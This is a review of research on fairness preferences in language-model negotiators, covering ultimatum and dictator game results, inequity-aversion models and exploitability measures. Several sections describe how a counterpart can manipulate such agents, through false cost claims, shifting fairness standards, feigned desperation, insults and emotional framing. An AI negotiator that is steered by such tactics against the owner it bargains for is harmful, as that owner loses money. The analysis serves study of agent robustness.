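# Fairness sensitivity in language-model negotiators and its exploitability

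## Fairness, repeated bargaining and exploitability

A language-model negotiator is a program, built on the kind of large language model behind ChatGPT, that bargains in ordinary text for a person or a firm. The other party may be a person or another such program. Human bargainers care about fairness as well as money. They turn down profitable deals they consider unfair, repay decent treatment, and make allowances for a counterpart who is short of cash. A program trained on human writing may pick up the same habits, and its owner may welcome them. But these habits are predictable, so a counterpart who knows that the program makes concessions for hardship has a reason to claim to be short of cash.

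For decades before language models could bargain, economists studied fairness sensitivity and its exploitation, mostly in games much simpler than a real negotiation. This section uses their terms. A fairness cue is anything in an offer, a message or past play that bears on whether a split is fair, such as a lopsided offer or a claim of need. Fairness sensitivity is how much an agent's offers and acceptances change with such cues when its own payoff stays fixed. For example, an agent that accepts $3 out of $6 but refuses $3 out of $20 is sensitive to fairness, while one that accepts both offers shows no sensitivity in this test.

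### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the standard tool for studying fairness in bargaining. A proposer offers a responder a split of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

If both players want only money, the responder accepts any positive amount, because a penny is better than nothing. The proposer can predict this and so offers a penny. This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction, and it leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. Without that requirement, any split can be an equilibrium. For example, if the responder's strategy is to reject anything under half, the proposer's best offer is half, even though a responder who wants only money would not actually reject a lower positive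 offer.

People do reject offers in practice. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, with German students and a few marks at stake. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the mean offer was 37% of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When the players came back a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

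Later experiments found slightly higher numbers but the same pattern. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. In a smaller collection of 875 offers in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% were below 20%. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) adds that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once the offer drops below 20%. Results vary a good deal around these averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one group in Peru that offered 26% on average and one in Japan that offered 51%. In data from CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected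 an offer of 30%.

The generous offers look mostly like prudence rather than kindness. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often people reject offers, a proposer earns the most money by offering 40% or 50%. Falk describes a variant by Bolton and Zwick, the "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her share but the proposer keeps his. Every proposer in the last five rounds made the selfish offer. A decent offer is therefore weak evidence that a proposer cares about fairness, since a greedy one who predicts rejections well would make it too. A rejection is better evidence of concern for fairness, because the responder gives up money by rejecting. The same caution applies to the language models that researchers have since used as proposers and responders.

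### What it costs to be behind, and to be ahead

Fehr and Schmidt put these preferences into a formula. For two players it is

U = own payoff − α · (amount behind) − β · (amount ahead)

where at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. This is inequity aversion: unequal payoffs count as a cost, separately for being behind and for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much (β is no larger than α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. The parameters have a fairly concrete meaning. A person who is behind and has an α of 1 will give up a dollar if that takes two dollars from the other player. A person who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over.

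Take a pie of 10 and an offer of s, less than half. The proposer keeps 10 − s, so the responder ends up behind by 10 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s) to her. Rejecting is worth zero, since both get nothing and nobody is behind. She therefore accepts when s(1 + 2α) is at least 10α, which makes her lowest acceptable offer

s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

At α = 0.5 that is 2.5, and at α = 1 it is 3.33. However large α gets, the threshold never reaches 5.

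Now suppose that the proposer knows the responder's α and has no great scruples himself. He offers exactly the threshold. A responder with an α of 1 goes home with 3.33, and a responder who cares only about money goes home with the smallest coin. Caring about being behind, when the other side knows about it, earns its holder more money than caring about money does. (By her own lights she has gained nothing, as her utility at the threshold is exactly zero. An owner who sent an agent to bargain and only wanted the cash would be delighted.)

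The word "knows" carries a lot of weight there. Fehr and Schmidt also considered a proposer who has only a rough idea of whom he faces. They assumed a population with four types of responder, and from their assumption one can work out what a selfish proposer earns by aiming his offer at each type's threshold:

| α | Assumed share of responders | Lowest acceptable offer | Responders who accept that offer | Proposer's average take |
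|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 | 60% | 4.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 | 90% | 6.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 | 100% | 5.56 |

The proposer's best offer is 3.33. Responders with an α of 0 also collect 3.33, because he cannot tell them apart from those with a higher α. Responders with an α of 4 reject the offer and get nothing, though they would have received 4.44 if he had recognised them. An aversion to being behind raises a responder's earnings when the proposer can see it, but can lower them when he cannot.

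Fehr and Schmidt chose those shares to fit the ultimatum results rather than estimating them. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) compiled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A responder with that α would reject any offer below about 2.41 out of 10.

Aversion to being ahead, measured by β, never leads a responder to reject, since with β below 1 any offer of half or more is worth taking. It does affect what a proposer offers. Each unit the proposer gives away costs 1 and narrows the lead by 2, which changes the proposer's utility by 2β − 1. This is positive once β exceeds 0.5, so such a proposer offers half to everyone. If the responder would have settled for 2.5, the proposer gives away 2.5 more than was needed for acceptance. Both α and β make an agent fairness sensitive, but α can strengthen its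 bargaining position as a responder, while a high β leads it to concede more than it has to as a proposer.

The formula is crude. It predicts that someone dividing money with a powerless partner will give either half or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% gave something in between. It also accounts only for the final split, though Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter. The economist Matthew Rabin had proposed in 1993 that people respond to intentions and are kind to those who mean well and harsh to those who don't. His idea is closer to reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who don't, and an agent can reciprocate without disliking unequal splits, or dislike them without reciprocating.

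### A lie about costs

Unlike players in the ultimatum game, the buyer and seller in an ordinary sale can't see the total gain they are dividing, so a fair-minded buyer can't tell how evenly a price splits it, whatever the value of α.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's true cost is 40, so the deal creates a surplus, or total gain, of 60. The buyer asks for the seller's cost and offers a price that splits the surplus equally. If the seller is honest, the price is 70 and each side gains 30. If the seller claims a cost of 60, the surplus appears to be only 40 and the price rises to 80. The seller then gains 40 and the buyer 20, but the deal looks fair to the buyer, who believes each side gained 20.

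The price under this rule is (100 + claimed cost)/2, so each unit the seller adds to the true cost raises the price by half a unit. The rule lets the seller claim a cost close to 100, where the buyer pays almost everything the good is worth to him. Inequity aversion doesn't protect the buyer, because it depends on the figures he believes. A buyer with an α above 1 would reject a price of 80 if he knew the true cost, because his gain of 20 would be 20 less than the seller's, but he accepts it because he doesn't know the true cost.

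Gullibility is part of the problem, since even a ruthless buyer who makes a single final offer loses by believing the claimed cost: he offers 60 instead of 40. But he uses the claim to estimate the lowest price the seller would take, and he can test that estimate by offering less and waiting. The fair buyer treats the cost as a reason to pay more. Under his rule, even firm evidence that the seller would have sold for 50 would not bring the price down to 50, so he has less reason to look for such evidence.

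### Three points of attack

The false cost distorts the facts to which the agent applies a fairness rule. A counterpart can also try to influence which rule the agent chooses or how willing it is to enforce that rule. All three tactics have precedents in experiments on people.

Proposers can benefit from missing information without lying. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch in which the proposer could choose to stay ignorant of what the responder would earn. Responders then accepted almost every offer, and proposers profited from not knowing. In another variant, the "yes-no game", the responder must accept or reject without seeing the offer, and proposers offer less than in the ordinary game. Responders can't object to unfairness they can't see, and they seem reluctant to punish unfairness that the proposer may not have intended.

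In almost any real deal, people can argue about which rule to use. Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles in the ultimatum game, and buyers paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder. Equal splits nearly vanished, and responders got around a third, in line with what the two sides had paid. When Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever did better in a quiz, equal sharing also became less common. These are respectable grounds for an unequal split, so a counterpart can work out which one favors them and then cite it. In the sale above, where the true cost of 40 is visible, an equal split of the surplus gives a price of 70, a markup of a quarter on cost gives 50, and "what my other customers pay" could give nearly any price. A counterpart can exploit an agent that finds several standards reasonable by repeatedly switching between them.

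Enforcement is the costly part, because a responder who rejects an unfair offer loses the money too. Grimm and Mengel, in another study that Güth and Kocher survey, made responders wait before answering, and they rejected fewer unfair offers. Competition does far more damage. Fehr and Schmidt consider one proposer facing several responders, any of whom can take the deal. If even one of them will accept anything, the rest cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, and in their model the only equilibrium offer is zero, however much the others hate being behind. An experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière came out close to that: by the fifth round 71% of responders were prepared to accept nothing at all. A seller who can credibly point to other buyers may not need to argue about fairness. (The agent, for its part, need not refuse every time. It is enough to refuse unfair offers often enough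 to make them unprofitable.)

### When the same parties meet again

A responder who rejects an offer in a single ultimatum game loses money, but if the same two parties will bargain again, she can recover the loss through better offers later. Suppose she rejects 2 out of 10, and the proposer then offers 5 in every later round instead of 2. The rejection costs her 2, and she gains 3 in each later round. If each round is followed by another with probability p, her expected gain is 3p/(1 − p), which exceeds 2 when p is above 0.4. Even a responder who cares only about money should then reject, provided that the proposer really does learn from the rejection.

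The general result behind this is the folk theorem. If the same parties keep meeting with no known last meeting, and each cares enough about the future, almost any division that gives each side more than the worst the other could force on it can be an equilibrium. The threat of later punishment keeps both sides to the division. The theorem shows that repetition permits fairness, although people sometimes cite it as showing that repetition produces fairness. A 90–10 split in every round is as much an equilibrium as 50–50, and which one a pair settles on depends on what each expects the other to tolerate.

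In theory, this argument fails when the players know which round is last. A money-maximiser accepts any offer in that round because there are no later rounds to influence. Punishing a low offer in the round before is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Güth and Kocher observe that people in experiments nevertheless cooperate when they know the number of rounds, and lapse only near the end.

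Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It is usually studied in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives 3 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, a player who always cooperates earns 0 and the defector earns 50. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. Constant defection is a poor choice against tit-for-tat, because the defector could have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. The strategy depends on reading the other side's moves correctly. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, they will take turns retaliating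 until another mistake ends the cycle.

Investment in better future offers does not explain all the rejections that people make, however. Most experiments that repeat the ultimatum game change the pairs each round, and responders still reject offers from proposers they won't meet again. Güth and Kocher report that in one such experiment, with 100 rounds, play converged quickly on the equal split rather than on an offer of a penny.

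Repeated bargaining also differs from one long negotiation, though the two are easy to confuse. Forty messages with a dealer about one used car are a single bargain, and the bargaining becomes repeated when the buyer returns for another purchase. Economists model the single long negotiation as a game of alternating offers, in which a refusal leads to a counteroffer and the pie shrinks with each delay. Falk works through a two-step case in which a pie of 100 shrinks to 25 if the first offer is refused. A responder who refuses can then claim at most 24, because the first player will accept a single unit over nothing. A money-maximising first player therefore opens by offering 25, and the responder accepts. Refusing is useful in this game only as a way to get better terms on the same pie, because there is no later purchase in which to reward or punish the other player.

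Even within a single negotiation, people give up money to avoid unfair terms. Ochs and Roth ran 760 such negotiations. Responders rejected 16% of first offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for less money than they had just refused.

### Measuring exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a fixed opponent. Exploitability is how far an agent falls below some benchmark when its opponent plays a best response to it. The result depends on the benchmark, and researchers use several.

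Game theorists usually measure exploitability against equilibrium play, which can give odd results. When a buyer splits the reported surplus, the seller's best response is to claim a cost just under 100, which leaves the buyer with almost nothing. But if the rules let the seller make a single final offer, a perfectly rational money-maximising buyer would also end up with almost nothing, so the gullible buyer's exploitability relative to equilibrium is about zero. If the benchmark is instead half the surplus, the same buyer has lost nearly all of his share. The responder with an α of 1 gets 3.33 out of 10 from a proposer who knows her preferences, which is well above what she would get in equilibrium play between money-maximisers but 1.67 short of an even split.

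Some settings have no surplus to divide. When an agent holds money and other agents ask for it, the natural measure is the share of that money the agent has lost by the end.

All of this assumes that someone can find the best response, but nobody can compute it for a negotiator that reads and writes free text. Researchers may instead train an opponent to extract as much as possible and record what the agent has left. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent with more training, or one that finds an argument the first never tried, might take more.

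## Language models in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, unlike in a free-text negotiation, a proposer's best response is easy to find. A responder's strategy is a list of the offers it accepts, so a proposer who knows the list makes the lowest offer on it. Researchers can compile this list for a language model by presenting each offer many times. It is harder to establish whether the list stays the same when the size of the pot, the wording or the number of rounds changes, and a proposer may control some of these.

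### What models offer

By default, most models offer close to half the pot. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had six models divide pots of $2 to $10. Mean offers ranged from 46% for GPT-4 to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 offered nearly the same share whatever the size of the pot. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, offered 46% to 48% whichever gender they assigned to the players. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), simulated agents with profiles from the World Values Survey offered an average of 41 out of 100, almost exactly the human figure.

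Models, like people, might make fair offers because they fear rejection. The dictator game tests this by removing the responder's ability to reject the offer, so a proposer motivated only by that fear would keep everything. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran the game 100 times on each of eight models. GPT-4o gave away 49.6% of the money on average and split it equally in 99% of trials. The human average is 28%, according to the benchmark figures in Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models more generous than people in this game.

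Fear of rejection can't explain that. Giving away half implies a β (how much the proposer dislikes being ahead) of at least 0.5, which is high enough for a proposer to overpay responders who would settle for less.

Li and Shirado also tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Giving fell in all four model families, to 42.0% for OpenAI's o1, 32.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and just under 30% for the reasoning versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. Even after this large drop, giving was near the human average rather than near zero.

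### What models accept

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tested the first language models to play as responders and found that the smaller ones accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate. Only the largest model's acceptance rate depended on the amount offered, and it also varied with the players' titles and genders.

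Later models do have thresholds, most of them low. The table gives Li and Shirado's averages for the lowest share of the pot each model accepted, and how much it gave in the dictator game. The last column, calculated from the average threshold, gives the α (the weight on getting less than the other player) that would produce it.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Lowest share accepted | Standard deviation of that share | Implied α |
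|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 10.0% | 11.8 points | 0.13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 6.8% | 14.2 points | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.6 points | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 7.6% | 8.8 points | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 10.0% | 11.5 points | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 21.9% | 3.4 points | 0.39 |

A person with the average human α of 0.467 would reject offers below about 24%, and only DeepSeek-R1 comes close to that threshold. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern, in which GPT, Qwen and Llama models accepted lower offers than people did, but DeepSeek did not.

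A model that makes generous offers may still accept low ones. GPT-4o offers half when it holds the money but accepts a tenth when it doesn't, so a proposer that splits evenly with a copy of GPT-4o gives 40 points more than the copy requires. Reasoning has no consistent effect on the lowest offer a model accepts. It lowered this threshold slightly in the OpenAI and Gemini families (though the difference for o1 was not statistically significant), but more than doubled it in DeepSeek's, and extended thinking raised Claude's too. "Calculated greed" therefore describes these models' offers better than their refusals.

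The standard deviations also matter to an opponent. GPT-4o's is larger than its mean, and since thresholds can't be negative, this implies that many are near zero and some are much higher. A proposer facing GPT-4o is like one who doesn't know what type of person he has met, and he will occasionally lose a deal because the threshold is high. DeepSeek-R1's thresholds cluster tightly around 22%, so a proposer facing that model can offer just above that range.

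Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, put the same unfair offer, €8 out of €40, to 17 open models more than 200,000 times in all. The models accepted it 80.4% of the time and a human comparison group 81.0%. The close match is a coincidence of averaging, because acceptance by individual models ranged from 19.6% for an uncensored version of Llama 2 to 100% for five models. At the models' average acceptance rate, a proposer who keeps €32 when the offer is accepted earns about €25.70 on average, compared with €20 from an equal split. The unfair offer earns more than the equal split as long as acceptance stays above 62.5%.

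### Estimates of α and β

Corazzini and colleagues fit the inequity-aversion formula to Gemma-7B and report an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542. That α implies a lowest acceptable offer of

10 × 0.454 / (1 + 2 × 0.454) = 2.38 out of 10,

practically the same as the average person's 2.41. But the threshold they observed was close to 1, and they describe the model as accepting any positive offer. The small pots probably explain the gap. Offers came in whole units and pots ran from 2 to 10, so even a responder who cares only about money may show a threshold of 1. Ross and colleagues, who used the same range of pots, compute α as s/(P − 2s) for a threshold s and a pot P. A threshold of 1 then gives an α of 0.125 when the pot is 10 and an α of 1 when the pot is 3. A counterpart who went by the published α would pay Gemma-7B more than twice what it settles for.

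The β estimates are worse. Ross and colleagues set β equal to one minus the share that the model offers, and the figure for Gemma-7B matches what this rule gives for an offer of about 46%. Under this rule, a proposer who offers nothing has a β of 1, the highest possible guilt, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave away 62% of its money, has a β of 0.38. Both papers conclude that models show more guilt and less envy than people. The dictator games support the claim about guilt for several models, but these β values do not.

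One result fits no α at all. In Ross and colleagues' tests LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer. An inequity-averse responder accepts an equal split, so this looks like a failure to play the game. (It is hard to exploit such an agent. It is also useless to its owner.)

### Personas

An owner can try to change how a model plays the game with an instruction. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, told GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness", and collected ten decisions from each Jerry at every offer from 0 to 10. They trained a small neural network to imitate each set of answers, then let a proposer learn by trial and error which offer earned it the most. Against the first Jerry, who refused offers below 2, play settled on a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Against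 the fair Jerry, it settled around 5 each. A third responder, which had learned only from its own winnings, accepted every offer, and the proposer learned to exploit that.

Because the proposer was learning a best response, this experiment measures exploitability directly. The human Jerry received 3 units less than an equal split, while the fair Jerry received almost an equal split. This result depends on the proposer having many rounds to discover the threshold. A proposer who met the fair Jerry only once, expecting an ordinary human, might offer 3 and leave both with nothing.

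Ferraz and colleagues tested five personas on their 17 models, from one that puts fairness before personal gain to one that ruthlessly pursues its own interests. As proposers, the models chose between an equal split and keeping 80%. The share of equal splits fell from 91% with the fairest persona to 17% with the most selfish, a steeper fall than among people with matching personality scores. The models' behavior as responders changed much less. They accepted the unfair €8 offer 69% of the time with the fairest persona, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most selfish. All of these rates are above 62.5%, the point at which an unfair offer earns the proposer no more than an equal split. Prompting a model to prioritize fairness therefore makes it a generous proposer but, on average, doesn't make it reject unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable.

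Assigning a model a personality can also leave it open to exploitation. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave copies of GPT-4 Turbo high or low levels of the five standard personality traits and had them divide $100 in a single negotiation of up to six rounds. They associate high openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism with fair behaviour, and low agreeableness and low openness with behaviour closer to money-maximising. When disagreeable agents reached a deal with agreeable ones, they took $67 if they moved first and $59 if they moved second. The highly agreeable agents did not do better than any other personality.

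Agreeable agents did better, though, when failed negotiations were counted as zero. Only 64.3% of these games ended in agreement, and disagreeable agents were among the worst at reaching one. They made no deals with each other or with highly conscientious agents. An owner choosing between the two personalities would need to know the likely opponents, because the agreeable agent does well against a mixed group but badly against an opponent chosen to exploit it.

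### Preference or memory

Memorization could also explain all of these results. The ultimatum game is one of the most written-about experiments in economics, and a model may be repeating what it has read. Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount, while people in experiments refuse offers below about a fifth of the total. A model could have learned either response from the literature, so neither acceptance nor rejection alone is evidence of a preference.

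Some prompts make it easy for a model to recall the game. The responder's instructions in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) open with the game's name in capitals, then call it an economic experiment. Ross and colleagues left the name out, but anyone who knows the game would recognise their description.

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a platform called NegotiationArena and tested GPT-4 on every offer from 0 to 10, twenty times each. In the standard game, GPT-4 accepted almost every positive offer. Its written reasoning sometimes named the ultimatum game, so it may have been reproducing the textbook answer. The researchers then added a turn, so that the second player answered the first player's offer with a counteroffer, which the first player had to accept or leave both with nothing. This last decision is the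 same as in the standard game, and a player maximising money would again accept any positive amount, but GPT-4 now accepted fairer splits more often.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had learned the rational answer for the familiar game but could not apply it to the version with an extra turn. That seems right, but the extra turn does more than make the game less familiar. The player who decides is now the one who held the money at the start, and has just seen the other side turn down an offer. People might well be quicker to reject an offer in that position too. The experiment shows that GPT-4's willingness to accept anything was easily disrupted, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had an underlying preference for fairness.

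Under the simple inequity-aversion formula, rejection depends on shares, so a responder who refuses 20% of $10 also refuses 20% of $10 billion. In NegotiationArena's longer version of the game, where players could make several counteroffers, the first player's share grew with the pot and reached almost 79% at $10 billion. Bianchi and colleagues note that people also reject less as stakes rise. A rejection threshold that falls as stakes rise counts against the simple formula, but it doesn't show whether the model has a human-like preference or is recalling human results.

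Researchers can also keep a game's rules and change its story, but models may still recognize the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote noughts and crosses as a number puzzle with the same structure, and the models' reasoning often identified the original from the rules alone. The ultimatum game has even fewer rules, so it is probably harder to disguise.

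Models may be repeating remembered behaviour in the ultimatum game, so Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to make that behaviour unprofitable. In one version, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points out of a pot of 100, so a responder who wants to earn the most should refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above it. He gave twelve open models a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50, in both the ordinary game and this version, and looked for the threshold at which each began to accept. Only the one model with reasoning training had its threshold where the new payoffs required. Two models' thresholds moved part of the way, two moved in the wrong direction, and three models never had a threshold. Another had a threshold only after the payoffs changed, at the level typical of people in the ordinary game.

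The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the reasoning model completed only part of the battery, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Most of the models tested did not reliably respond to the payoff for refusing, which is a more basic failure than confusing fairness with memory. In the ordinary game, an agent that accepts every offer never does worse than its fallback of zero. But if refusing would have earned it 40 points, an agent that accepts 20 loses 20. A buying agent can lose money the same way by accepting an offer when another seller has quoted a better price.

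Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, summarise earlier studies as finding that models reject low offers unless told to act purely to maximise money. If the instruction works, the models weren't rejecting offers because they couldn't work out that accepting pays more. This doesn't establish that the rejections came from a preference, because a model that can play a maximiser on request may have been playing a typical human before.

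Even an owner who only wants the agent to refuse bad offers has reason to care whether it does so from preference or from memory. Recalled behaviour depends on the agent recognising the game, so it may not carry over to a real sale, where the counterpart won't identify the exchange as an ultimatum game.

### What an opponent can change

A responder that accepts any positive offer gets one unit from a proposer who knows its strategy. A responder with a fixed threshold gets that threshold, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be about 22 out of 100. This is 28 less than an equal split, but the proposer cannot lower it by talking. If the threshold depends on wording, the proposer can use wording to lower it before making an offer, so the responder is guaranteed only the lowest threshold the proposer can talk it into.

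The persona experiments don't show that an opponent can influence the model, because the model's owner wrote the instruction. An opponent can normally use only its own messages, and in NegotiationArena their tone did affect GPT-4's concessions. In the game with several counteroffers, GPT-4 holding $100 almost never gave an ordinary opponent more than half. When the researchers told the opponent to be cunning and insulting, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that produced a winner. Feigned desperation worked as well. But the insults also led to refusals that ended many negotiations and cancelled the gain, so the abusive player's average takings stayed at about $49, the same as without insults.

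Emotional text can shift the threshold at which a model accepts offers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on chose between gambles almost exactly by expected value. Yet when they induced sadness or disgust, it rejected more unfair offers, as people do. A proposer gains nothing from more rejections, and the study doesn't show that a bargaining message could induce the opposite mood. But it suggests that reasoning doesn't protect a model from emotional influence, and they report that reasoning models followed emotional prompts more faithfully than other models did.

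Across the five games in Bin Tareaf's study, changing what the agents were told, such as by describing the actions in moral terms, altered their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information in a different form did so in only 8 of 71. An opponent who calls his offer fair, or a refusal spiteful, is changing what the agent is told.

Giving a model more time to think may not help either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort in 720 supply-chain negotiations. More effort produced quicker deals, but the buyer's share of the surplus stayed between 36.5% and 41.4% and did not differ significantly between levels.

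There is little evidence on repeated play. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* had 300 pairs of agents play ten rounds of the ultimatum game and reports that they adapted over the rounds much as people do. Li and Shirado studied repeated play in a different game, in which four players choose whether to pay into a common fund. GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and cut back when grouped with o1, which contributed far less. That looks like reciprocity, but GPT-4o cut back too slowly to prevent a loss, and o1 earned more than GPT-4o within the mixed groups. Neither experiment included an opponent that tried to learn a model's threshold in the early rounds and then keep its offers at that level.

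## Fairness or mere concession: models compared with people and computed opponents

A language model that offers half the pot may care about fairness, or it may only be eager to reach agreement. Its response to a bad offer shows which. A fair agent rejects offers that shortchange it and improves offers that shortchange the other side. A conceding agent also improves the other side's deal, but it accepts bad deals for itself. In the inequity-aversion formula, a fair agent has a substantial α (aversion to getting less than the other side) and a substantial β (aversion to getting more), while a conceding agent has only the β.

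By this test, GPT-4o looks more conceding than fair, because it gave away half its money as a dictator and accepted a tenth of the pot as a responder. Comparisons of models with people often blur this distinction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 of them and finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. An owner learns little from a finding this broad, because in the ultimatum game a responder who plays the equilibrium accepts a penny and a fair responder refuses it.

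### A game with coloured chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and a purpose-built program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents. Each player privately values the other colours at amounts drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to trade. Each player makes three proposals, and players cannot send messages. Each player earns the amount their chips have gained in value by the end.

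The human players were 216 people recruited online and paid according to their gains. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The program, a Bayesian agent, assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and rules out any that contradict their past decisions. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any trade that yields it a gain.

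The table gives the results for the three-colour version. The maximum surplus is the largest total gain that a planner who knew everyone's values could arrange without leaving any player worse off.

| Players | Share of maximum surplus | Proposer's average gain when accepted | Chips given per chip received, accepted proposals | Chips given per chip received, rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
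| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o and people produced nearly the same total surplus. But in its accepted proposals GPT-4o gave about seven chips for every four it received, and it gained little more than a third of what human proposers did. Yet the prompt told the models to make as much money as possible and to propose only trades that gained them something. In the two-colour version, Gemini even lost about 30 cents on average per accepted proposal, so some of the apparent generosity may be poor arithmetic.

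Total surplus hides all this because it ignores who gets the gain. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, moving the chip creates 70 cents of surplus whatever the price. Every group also contained only one type of player. Whatever one GPT-4o player conceded, another GPT-4o player collected, and each of them had turns at both. A lone GPT-4o among harder bargainers would concede without collecting. Qian and colleagues warn of exactly this, but they never mixed the types, so they found a habit that an opponent could exploit and did not measure how much the opponent would gain. (Concession had a cost even among copies. GPT-4o players often committed their chips early and then couldn't take a better trade that came along later.)

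The evidence that people were being fair is weaker. It rests mainly on their tendency to swap chips one for one, which does not guarantee equal gains. Suppose the proposer gives up a chip he values at 20 cents for one he values at 90, while the responder gives up a chip worth 50 cents to her for one worth 60. He gains 70 cents and she gains 10. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, also proposed one-for-one swaps about 90% of the time, but that is little reason to credit them with a strong sense of fairness. When people described their strategies afterwards, 112 responses mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. However, people could not see how much the other players valued their chips, so the number of chips was the only fairness cue they had.

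The Bayesian agents' lead calls for similar caution. Their proposals were aggressive and often failed, but the responders never rejected a profitable trade out of pride. Human responders might, in which case the same proposals would earn less.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A concession can be good bargaining if the agent gives up little that it values and gets something in return. To find such trades, an agent has to know what its counterpart values. In the Salesforce study *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents this knowledge and checked whether they benefited from it.

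Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, interior and warranty. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored outcomes from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

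| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

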